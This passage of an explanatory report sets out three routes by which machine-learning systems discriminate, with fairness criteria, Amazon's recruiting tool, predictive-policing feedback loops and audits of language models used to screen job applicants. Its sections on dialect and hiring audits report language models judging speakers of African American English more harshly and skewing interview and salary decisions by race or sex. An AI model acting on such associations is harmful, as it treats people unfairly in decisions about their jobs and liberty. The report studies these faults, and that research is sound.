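# Data bias, reporting bias and implicit bias: three ways machine-learning systems come to discriminate

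## What bias, discrimination and the three routes mean

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer system to work less well for some groups of people than for others, or to give them worse outcomes without good reason. It became a public concern with the spread of machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Banks, hospitals, universities, courts and employers now use such software to help make decisions about people. Abeba Birhane (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces the academic study of the problem to the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a dispute in 2016 established the field. That year, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of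 white defendants.

A system can treat a minority unfairly because its data record past discrimination (here called data bias), because the minority is scarce in the data (reporting bias), or because few of the people who build it belong to the minority (implicit bias).

### A model that scores job applicants

Suppose a company wants software to score job applicants and has files on 10,000 people who applied in past years. These files are the training data, the examples from which the model learns. The features are the details each file records about the applicant, such as years of experience, degree, previous employers and home postcode. The label is the answer attached to each file, which the model learns to predict.

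The company has to choose that label. It could use "hired" or "not hired", or it could use the supervisor's rating after a year, which is closer to what it wants to know but exists only for the people it hired. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, a survey for philosophers, show how much such a choice can matter. A university that wants to predict "student success" could use first-year or second-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, using first-year grades will put them at a disadvantage in decisions about admission or financial aid.

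Fitting the model is a search for a good rule. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, give the usual form. Write *x*ᵢ for the features of applicant *i*, *y*ᵢ for the label (1 for hired, 0 for not hired) and *f* for a rule that turns features into a score. The computer looks for the rule that makes the total of the squared misses as small as possible:

L(*f*) = Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)²

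In a simple model, *f* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and fitting means adjusting the weights until L stops falling. The company then sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the model recommends everyone who scores above it.

To test the model, the company holds back some of the files during fitting, say 2,000, and then compares the model's scores with the labels on those files. This measures only agreement with the labels, which may be wrong about who would have done the job well. If managers used to turn down good applicants from a minority, a model that accurately reproduces their decisions will perform well on the test.

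An average can also mislead. Suppose 95% of the held-back files belong to the majority, and the model errs on 4% of those. Even if it errs on 30% of the minority's files, its overall error rate is only 5.3%. The difference between the two groups' error rates, here 26 percentage points, is called the error gap. The company will see it only if it reports the model's performance for each group as well as overall, a practice called disaggregated evaluation.

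Race and sex are protected attributes, characteristics on which the law or ethics forbids discrimination. Deleting them from the data rarely achieves much, because other features can serve as proxies, meaning that they stand in for the missing attribute, as a postcode may for race. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains why this problem grows with the number of features. When the chapter was written, visiting the website Pinterest was slightly correlated with being female in the United States, but the correlation was much too weak to reveal anyone's sex. A browsing history contains many such weak correlations, and together they can reveal a person's sex with good accuracy. A model trained without the column for sex will recover the same information from the remaining columns and can end up with essentially the same rule.

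A proxy can also be something other than a column in a table, such as the dialect of a text. Birhane cites 2024 work by Hofmann and colleagues in which large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, made racist associations from dialect without any mention of race. Labels can be proxies too. "Hired" stands in for "able to do the job", and may do so poorly.

### Bias as error and bias as unfairness

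In statistics, bias is systematic error, as opposed to random error, which averages out. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) is Special Publication 1270 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It starts from this definition but finds it too narrow for the risks that AI poses. A model that scores every applicant ten points too high is statistically biased, but the ranking does not change and no group is disadvantaged. A model that exactly predicts the decisions of prejudiced managers is unfair, even though it has no statistical bias with respect to those decisions.

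Fazelpour and Danks treat bias as systematic deviation from a norm, and ask whether that norm is statistical, moral, social or of another kind. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, think this definition is too broad, since it would make any crime a bias towards breaking the law. They instead define a bias as a break in a relevant symmetry. A coin can be biased without anyone having done wrong. They distinguish "error biases", which are mismatches between a model and the world, from "inequality biases", which are differences in how a system treats members of different groups. An inequality bias may be harmless or even desirable. They give the example of a financial questionnaire that asks US citizens about their green-card status, and say it would be better if it treated citizens and non-citizens differently.

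The three routes concern bias as unfairness, but machine learning also needs a purely technical kind of bias. As Hellström and colleagues explain, infinitely many rules will fit any set of files perfectly, and most of them are useless on new applicants. The designer therefore has to favour some rules over others in advance, a preference researchers call inductive bias. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, sorted 6,520 articles by topic and found that some research communities treat bias as a parameter to tune. An article about reducing bias may therefore have nothing to do with discrimination.

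Discrimination comes in two forms. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating a person less favourably than others in a similar position because of a protected attribute. The company would do this if it marked applicants down for being women. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. Preferring applicants who live near the office would be an example if the city is segregated and few members of the minority live nearby. The legal tests vary by country and statute. Indirect discrimination is the more obvious danger for a model with many proxies, because a rule can harm a group without referring to it.

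The kind of harm also varies. In lecture slides for a Stanford course, Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021) define allocation harm as unequally extending or withholding opportunities, resources or information. A suitable applicant whom the model rejects suffers this harm. But a system can also demean a group without allocating anything. Birhane recalls the Google photo application that labelled Black people as "gorillas", and Schwartz and colleagues count it as a harm in itself when online information stigmatises people by race, age or gender. If the company's software illustrates every job advertisement for engineers with a picture of a man, the pictures suggest that women are not engineers, even if no particular woman has lost a job. Most of the literature on algorithmic fairness deals with allocation, and so do the formal criteria that follow.

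### Three criteria on one set of numbers

Suppose the company has 200 new applicants, 100 from the majority and 100 from the minority. Suppose it also knows for certain which applicants are suited, meaning they would do the job well, though this never happens in practice. In the majority 60 are suited, and in the minority 30 are. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who are suited, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. The gap need not reflect any difference in talent; it could come from schooling, or from who heard about the vacancy.

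| | Majority | Minority | Minority, if the model met equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited applicants | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Suited and recommended | 48 | 18 | 24 |
| Unsuited applicants | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Unsuited but recommended | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| Share of the whole group recommended | 56% | 25% | 38% |
| Share of the suited recommended | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of the unsuited recommended | 20% | 10% | 20% |
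| Share of those recommended who are suited | 86% | 72% | 63% |

Demographic parity requires the model to give favourable predictions to the same share of each group. The model in the first two columns fails because it recommends 56% of the majority and 25% of the minority. Equal opportunity requires that people who merit a favourable prediction receive one equally often in each group. The model fails this test too, since it recommends 80% of suited applicants in the majority and 60% in the minority. Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and also that people who do not merit a favourable prediction receive one equally often in each group. The model fails the added condition as well, because it recommends 20% of unsuited applicants in the majority and 10% in the minority.

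Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was a bad criterion, for reasons Dwork and colleagues had already set out. One complaint is that a company can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among the majority and carelessly among the minority, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. A model may do this without anyone intending it if it has hardly any training data on the minority. *Classification* adds that the carelessly chosen recruits then do worse in the job, which gives their group a bad track record that will be in the next year's training data.

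The other complaint is that demographic parity rules out even a perfect model. A model that recommended exactly the 60 suited people in the majority and the 30 in the minority would make no mistakes but would still violate demographic parity.

This second complaint is weaker when the labels are suspect. In practice, the company does not know who is suited and has only supervisors' ratings. If the supervisors were prejudiced, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reproduce that prejudice and still satisfy both equal opportunity and equalized odds as measured against those ratings. *Classification* acknowledges that meeting such a criterion against an inadequate label "does no good". Demographic parity does not use labels, so errors in them cannot affect whether a model satisfies it. The choice between the criteria therefore depends a good deal on how far one trusts the labels.

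It would be convenient to demand all of them at once. Simple algebra stands in the way. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of its suited members whom the model recommends, and *f* now the share of its unsuited members whom it recommends. The share of the whole group that gets a recommendation is

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*)

Under equalized odds, *t* and *f* are the same in both groups and only *p* can differ. If *p* differs, so do the recommended shares, unless *t* equals *f*, in which case the model recommends suited and unsuited people at the same rate and is useless for telling them apart. With *t* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.2, the model recommends 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 56%, of the majority and 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 38%, of the minority, as in the last column of the table.

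Equal opportunity on its own is easier to reconcile with demographic parity. The model could recommend 24 suited members of the minority and 32 unsuited ones, for a total of 56. But it would then recommend 46% of the minority's unsuited applicants, compared with 20% of the majority's.

The bottom row of the table shows another conflict, the one behind the COMPAS dispute. Under equalized odds, 86% of the recommended majority applicants are suited but only 63% of the recommended minority applicants are, so a recommendation is weaker evidence that a minority applicant is suited. Predictive parity is the condition that the same score should be equally reliable in every group. COMPAS roughly met it, but ProPublica's complaint was about unequal error rates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, computer scientists then proved that no tool can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized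 odds when base rates differ, unless it never makes a mistake. The proof is not disputed, but Green and Hu, whom the encyclopedia cites, question its importance, objecting that a conflict between statistical measures does not by itself make fairness impossible.

A failed criterion does not show what caused the failure. All three criteria use only the model's predictions, the outcomes and the applicants' groups. Hardt and colleagues proved that no measure using only these quantities can distinguish certain situations that have different causes and may call for different judgements about fairness. The gap between 80% and 60% in the table could have come from any of the three routes.

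### The three routes

Data bias means training data that record past discrimination in their labels or features, however many people they cover. Suppose that half of the company's 10,000 files belong to women, and that for years its managers rejected qualified women. Those women's files are labelled "not hired", so the model learns to predict the same for other women. Features can also record discrimination. If earlier employers promoted men faster, "most senior post held" understates what the women can do. Another 10,000 files from the same managers would not help, because they would contain the same discrimination.

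This definition covers two cases that Fazelpour and Danks keep separate. In the first, the company gave its minority employees less training and they do perform worse, so the data accurately describe an unjust world. In the second, minority employees perform as well as others, but a prejudiced supervisor rates them lower, so the label is false. A new applicant may get the same low score in either case, but better measurement would correct only the false label.

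Reporting bias means that a group is under-represented in the data. Suppose this time that the managers decided every case fairly, but only 150 of the 10,000 files belong to the minority, many of whose members studied abroad. Most of the foreign colleges appear in the files once or twice, if at all, so the model has little basis for telling a strong degree from a weak one. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a set of face images made by downloading pictures of celebrities. Software trained on it will probably do worse on people from groups that are rare among celebrities.

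Implicit bias means assumptions and blind spots that enter a system because some groups are scarce among its developers. Suppose the files are fair and plentiful, but the five developers, none of whom has ever taken leave to raise a child, decide that unbroken employment shows commitment and make it a feature of the model. Or suppose they test the model only on all applicants together because nobody thinks to check each group separately. Google's online machine-learning course includes the example of a developer who programs a gesture-recognition model to read a shake of the head as "no", although it means "yes" in some regions. This example shows only that such mistakes are possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether a more mixed team would make fewer of them.

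The different routes can produce similar patterns in the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that under-representation can produce spurious correlations between a sensitive characteristic and other features, much like those produced by historical injustice. If the data include only five people from some group and four of them happened to do badly, the model may learn to associate the group with doing badly, even though nobody discriminated. Identifying the route requires knowing how the data came about.

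### Other names, and NIST's division

These three terms are not a standard set, and there is no agreed original source for grouping them. Each term also has other meanings in published work.

"Data bias" is often used more broadly than it is here. Jarrahi and colleagues use it for research on the quality, annotation and representativeness of data, which covers both data bias and reporting bias as defined above. Writers who want to separate the two usually speak of historical bias and representation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does this. Its example of historical bias is Amazon's hiring tool, whose data "faithfully records an unjust world", and its example of representation bias is commercial face classifiers that failed on darker-skinned women. Many of these labels follow Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), which lists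 seven sources, but historical bias is also called social bias, life bias and structural bias. *Bias by Design?* (2025) compared the vocabulary of nine papers on sources of bias and found broad agreement about the stages at which bias enters a system, but much less about what to call it.

"Reporting bias" is the easiest of the three terms to misunderstand. In Google's course it means that the frequency of events in a dataset does not match their frequency in the world, typically because people write down what is unusual and leave out what is ordinary. Linguists use the term in much the same way, for what people leave unsaid. The course's example is online book reviews, which come mostly from readers who loved or hated the book, so a model that learns from them handles lukewarm reviews badly. This example does not involve a minority group, and the scarcity of a group in the data is closer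 to what Google calls selection bias. Schwartz and colleagues use "human reporting bias" differently, to mean people's habit of relying on automated systems instead of looking for information themselves.

Psychologists use "implicit bias" more narrowly, to mean automatic associations in a person's mind, such as a faster link between men and careers than between women and careers. Google defines it as assumptions from one's own experience that do not hold more generally. That is closer to the sense used here, although it does not mention who is on the team. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson used the term differently in a talk reported by DataIQ, an outlet for the data industry, in which she distinguished implicit, accidental and deliberate sources of bias. By "implicit" bias she meant what a machine absorbs from ordinary culture through its data, which this report calls data bias. She used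 "accidental" for the ignorance of insufficiently diverse teams, which this report includes under implicit bias.

The best-known official classification of bias is in NIST's Special Publication 1270, where Schwartz and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose rules and norms favour some groups. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and processing errors. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of individuals and groups. NIST illustrated its announcement of the report with an iceberg that has technical biases above the water and human and systemic biases below. Systemic bias seems at first to correspond to data bias, statistical bias to reporting bias, and human bias to implicit bias.

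The three routes match the categories of Schwartz and colleagues only loosely. A prejudiced supervisor's rating is a clear case of data bias, but Schwartz and colleagues call a label that poorly represents what it should measure "measurement bias" and class it as statistical bias. They split the implicit route in two, treating how an organisation puts its teams together and who controls the decisions as systemic matters, and the blind spots of team members as human biases. Some of their entries have no counterpart among the three routes. For example, a recruiter who accepts every score because it came from a computer shows a human bias they call automation complacency. This can happen even if the model's data were fair and complete and its developers came from every group concerned.

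## Data bias: how past discrimination enters a model

Data bias covers both accurate records of an unjust world and labels that are false because somebody's judgement was prejudiced. Suresh and Guttag (2019) call the first historical bias and class the second as measurement bias in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an early version of the framework mentioned above.

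Their example of historical bias is an image search. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. A search for "CEO" that returned 95 men and 5 women would have been accurate, and checking the data would have revealed no mistake. Google still changed its results to show more women. Whether it should have depends on what an image search is for.

A biased label is an error in the data itself. An arrest is used as a measure of crime, a manager's rating as a measure of ability, or a diagnosis as a measure of illness, although doctors more often miss some painful conditions in women. One widely used health-care score used past spending as a measure of medical need. Random errors in such labels would do little lasting harm, because they average out as the data grow, but errors that fall more heavily on one group cause damage. If a factory watches some workers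 more closely than others, it will record more of their mistakes, and the record will seem to justify the closer watch.

Suresh and Guttag use a story about two engineers to show why the source of a problem matters. One engineer builds a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from human assessors' ratings, and it marks women down. He also collects many more files on women, but his model does not improve because the new files come with the same kind of ratings.

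### How the pattern gets into the scores

Suppose the company that wants to score job applicants has files on 1,000 past applicants, 500 men and 500 women, all equally well suited to the job. The managers hired 300 of the men and 150 of the women. The label, "hired", records whether each applicant got the job.

If sex is the only feature, the model must give one score, *s*, to all the men and another to all the women. For the men, the squared misses add up to

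300(*s* − 1)² + 200*s*²

which is smallest when *s* is 300/500, or 0.6. The same calculation gives the women 0.3. Under this measure of error, the best score for any set of files that look alike to the model is the share of them with the favourable label. The managers' preference therefore passes straight into the scores without anyone having programmed it.

With a threshold of 0.5, the model now recommends every man and no women, whereas the managers favoured men by two to one. Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, criticises the slogan "bias in, bias out" for implying that data is the only cause of bias. This example supports her criticism, because the labels produced the difference in scores, but the company's choice of threshold meant that the difference excluded women entirely.

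Suppose the company deletes the column for sex. The files still show where each applicant studied, and 400 of the women but only 50 of the men went to colleges with mostly female students. The managers paid no attention to colleges, but they hired only 150 of these 450 people (120 women and 30 men), or 33%. Of the other 550, they hired 300 (30 women and 270 men), or 55%. College therefore predicts the label, but only because it predicts sex, and the model gives lower scores to applicants from the mostly female colleges.

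| What the model can see | Average score, men | Average score, women | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.60 | 0.30 | 100% | 0% |
| College only | 0.52 | 0.38 | 90% | 20% |
| College and one more clue of equal strength | 0.55 | 0.35 | 81% | 4% |

Deleting the column cut the gap in average scores from 30 points to 15. But the model still recommends 90% of the men and 20% of the women, a wider gap than the managers' own. It also rejects 50 men because of the colleges they attended.

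The last row adds a second clue, such as club membership, that is as closely tied to sex as college is and otherwise unrelated to college. The model can give each combination of clues its own score, and the gap in average scores widens again, to 20 points. A real résumé contains far more than two clues, and with enough of them the results would come close to those in the top row. The company could still truthfully say that it had never used sex as an input.

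### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon seems to have run into this problem in practice. Nearly everything known about the case comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project.

Amazon reportedly began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system did not rate men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.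 It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said the edits did not rule out other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates, as one would expect from the table above. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Dastin gives no figures for how large the penalties were or how many women they affected. His sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Nobody has shown that any woman lost a job because of the tool. It also often recommended unqualified people, with results that seemed almost random, and Dastin's sources gave this as one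 reason for closing the project.

The article's biggest omission is that it never identifies the label. If the label was "hired" and Amazon had hired the same share of female applicants as male applicants, the word "women's" would not have predicted hiring, except by chance, however few women had applied. A penalty on the word would therefore suggest past discrimination, or at least a past difference in hiring rates. But if the models instead scored applicants by their resemblance to Amazon's existing engineers, the scarcity of women among those engineers would have been enough to produce the penalty, even if every earlier decision had been fair.

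In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that the tool favored applicants who resembled Amazon's engineers. She says the women's colleges were "presumably" ones that few Amazon engineers had attended, which is a sensible guess. Amazon's tool is the standard illustration of data bias, but the scarcity of women in its data may explain the penalties just as well as past discrimination does.

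### Patrols that produce their own evidence

A hiring tool in regular use would choose the people whose careers become its next training data. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) calls this a runaway feedback loop and gives Amazon as an example, although Dastin reports no such loop there. The better-studied case is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols.

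*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records for 2010 showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. To compare this pattern with drug use, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's make-up. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and was roughly equal across racial groups, so the arrests reflected where the police had been.

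They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor, on the arrest records and noted which places it would have flagged on each day of 2011. It would have directed police attention to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, but in a segregated city, place is a proxy for race. PredPol argued that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" (The Markup, 2021).

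These biased labels create a feedback loop when patrols find crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Lum and Isaac simulated this by increasing recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and feeding the new records back into it. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places rose increasingly far above those for the rest of the city.

Critics objected that drug users may not commit their offences near home, which would undermine the comparison with the survey. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that the loop does not depend on the survey, because it would distort even a representative set of records. That seems right. But the 20% figure is an assumption, so the simulation can show how a loop would work in Oakland but not that one occurred.

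Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics. Suppose a police force has one officer and two districts, A and B, and each day chooses a district at random in proportion to the crimes on record. Let *x* be the share of patrols that go to A. Let *a* be the chance that a patrol in A finds a crime, and *b* the chance in B. Then the share of new discoveries that come from A is

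*xa* / (*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*)

If the districts have the same crime rate, *a* and *b* cancel and the result is *x*. The records then tend to keep whatever split they began with, and the force never learns that the districts are alike. Now let *a* be 10% and *b* 11%. If patrols start evenly split, A supplies 47.6% of discoveries, which is the correct share. But as patrols follow the records, A's share of patrols falls towards that figure, and at 47.6% of patrols A supplies only 45.2% of discoveries. Older records slow this decline but don't stop it. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B, even though the two rates differ by only one percentage point.

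Most police forces also record crimes that residents report, and these reports come in regardless of where officers are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. By their formula, if reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, B ends up with 53.6% of patrols when it should have 52.4%. Of the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, the busier one would get about 60% when it should have 56.7%. Without reports, it would get all the patrols. These errors are fairly small, but the calculation makes the generous assumption that people in every district report crime equally readily.

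A repair also follows from the mathematics. If the force patrols a district on 90% of days, it should discard 90% of the records of crimes its officers discover there, and only 10% of those discovered in a district patrolled on 10% of days. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this kept the forecasts close to the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. The repair corrects for where the police patrolled but not for whom they chose to arrest there, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if the records misstate crime in other ways.

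The main field evidence conflicts with the Oakland findings. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map of twenty small target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a police analyst, and they did not know which. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but more crime took place there too, and arrests per crime were no higher.

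This evidence comes from the same kind of algorithm that Lum and Isaac tested. (Mohler was also the lead author of the 2015 work that set out PredPol's method.) But it does not test the loop they described. The Los Angeles system learned from burglaries and car thefts, which victims mostly report, and Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a force uses arrest data. The study compared the algorithm with human analysts, so a null result means the algorithm was no worse than they were. Because the two kinds of map alternated at random in the same neighbourhoods, a distortion that built up slowly could have affected both.

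More recent work is similarly mixed. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that in Baltimore predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than the older practice of targeting known hotspots. It did not find the bias specifically against Black neighbourhoods that Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland. In most scenarios, however, predictive policing amplified bias faster. Police have meanwhile moved on to other kinds of prediction. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that the US Border Patrol uses AI to search licence-plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flag cars for officers to stop. If the results of those stops go back into the system, it could develop the same feedback loop.

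### Dialect and language models

A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web. No manager has labelled the examples, but the writing contains the prejudices of the people who wrote it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for prejudice in language models against speakers of African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States.

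Hofmann and colleagues borrowed a method from linguistics. A model reads a short text in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and completes a sentence about the kind of person who would say it. It then does the same for a version in standard English. The prompts never mention race. The researchers compared the probability of words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" after texts in each dialect. They used 2,019 tweets with standard English translations and another set of tweets without matched meanings, and tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

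The models associated the dialect with worse traits than Americans had ascribed to Black people in any of the comparison surveys, which went back to 1933. They also matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written, they convicted speakers of the dialect 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When the crime was first-degree murder, they sentenced speakers of the dialect to death 27.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 22.8% of the time. No court works like this, so the figures are best read as a measure of the association, not as forecasts of sentencing.

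When Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable, and the leading associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive. Developers had trained both models with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the answers they prefer. Hofmann and colleagues think developers knew to remove open racism but did not think of dialect. This is another example of the proxy problem, because the training addressed explicit mentions of race but not dialect, which can stand in for race.

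Prejudice in the training text explains the finding better than unfamiliarity alone, although the dialect is rarer in web text than standard English. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. The models' responses to texts in Appalachian English, or with random errors, did not account for the effect either.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with three newer models, all from 2024: LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Each model rated the 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When shown one tweet at a time, the models rated standard English higher on good traits and lower on bad ones, though most of the differences were small to moderate. The largest were for how articulate the writer seemed, with an average of about 0.6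 to 0.7 times the standard deviation of the differences.

The gap generally widened when a model was given both tweets together, though less so in some other versions of LLaMA. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised differences grew by about half on average. Employers who ask a model to rank applicants are requesting this kind of comparison, so tests on single texts may understate the problem. In side-by-side comparisons, naming the dialect widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that open prejudice had largely disappeared.

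*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a different fault in six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They tended to continue a text in standard English even when everything before it was in African American English. A scarcity of the dialect in the training data could more easily explain this, because a model trained mostly on standard English will tend to produce standard English.

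### Audits of models that screen applicants

Tests using names have produced rather different results from tests using dialect. For decades economists have tested employers by sending out matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did the same with 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote pairs of profiles with the same sex, age, education and work history, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview.

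GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. It favored the white name in 953 of these pairs and the Black name in 443. The difference is 2.12% of all pairs. Gao and colleagues put the corresponding gap among human recruiters at large American companies at 1.6 percentage points.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results lose significance after correction for the number of tests. The results for sex shifted similarly. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

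Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training that developers add after a model has learned from text. That is plausible, since a preference for Black and female applicants can hardly have been copied from past discrimination against them. But they did not test this explanation, and they measured the pattern before the reversal in only one model.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other audits, both from 2025, with results that differ from those above. An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details about the employer and found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not remove these gaps.

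Keita and colleagues found that models estimated higher salaries for men than for women with the same qualifications. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. Differences by race were less consistent.

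The female versions also described the applicant in stereotypically feminine words such as "empathetic", while the male versions used words such as "decisive", so the name alone might not explain the gap. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a further test on 300 résumés in which they varied the words and the name separately. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models given the role of an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four given the role of a senior expert. Where they detected this effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

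The audits need not contradict each other. Whether to interview somebody is a judgement about what ought to happen, and developers have trained models to be careful about such judgements. A salary estimate is closer to a forecast. Women earn less than men on average, and a model trained on data that reflect this gap may reproduce it. If so, the pay gap in Keita and colleagues' results is a clear case of historical bias, and a company that used the estimates to set its offers would preserve it. An audit of one task is a poor guide to how the same model will perform on another.

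### Can an accurate model be biased?

Some people will reply that a model which predicts accurately from accurate records is not biased, and that an unwelcome forecast reflects a problem in the world rather than in the model.

The reply fails when the label is biased, because the records are not accurate. Even a perfect forecast of drug arrests in Oakland would have been a bad guide to drug use.

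Historical bias is harder to deal with because the forecast is correct, so it isn't biased in the statistical sense. Refusing to use it also has a downside. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they had accurate crime forecasts and ignored them for fear of bias. The answer matters to people who live with a lot of burglary, many of whom belong to minorities.

Still, an accurate forecast does not determine how it should be used. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to score job seekers by their prospects. As *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* recounts, it gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. If employers discriminate against these groups, the low scores may have been accurate. But the service could have used the same scores to give these people more help.

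Decisions like this also change the data later used to check the model. A woman who gets no training because the model rates her job prospects as poor will probably take longer to find work, and her record will then match the prediction. Part of the model's measured accuracy therefore comes from the decisions it influenced.

Suresh and Guttag call historical bias "a normative concern with the state of the world", but people who accept that description may still disagree about who should act on it. An employer may fairly say that it did not run the schools or set other companies' wages. That excuse is much less convincing from a company whose own managers made the record, or from a public agency that exists to help people find work.

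## Correcting data that record discrimination

The engineer whose hiring model marked women down could not fix it by adding more files, because the new files contained the same biased ratings. He needed to train it on a different label. Where a better label exists, switching to it is the strongest remedy for data bias, because it removes the error instead of compensating for it. The best evidence for this comes from American health care.

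### A health-care score that predicted cost

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to pick out the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' later medical records.

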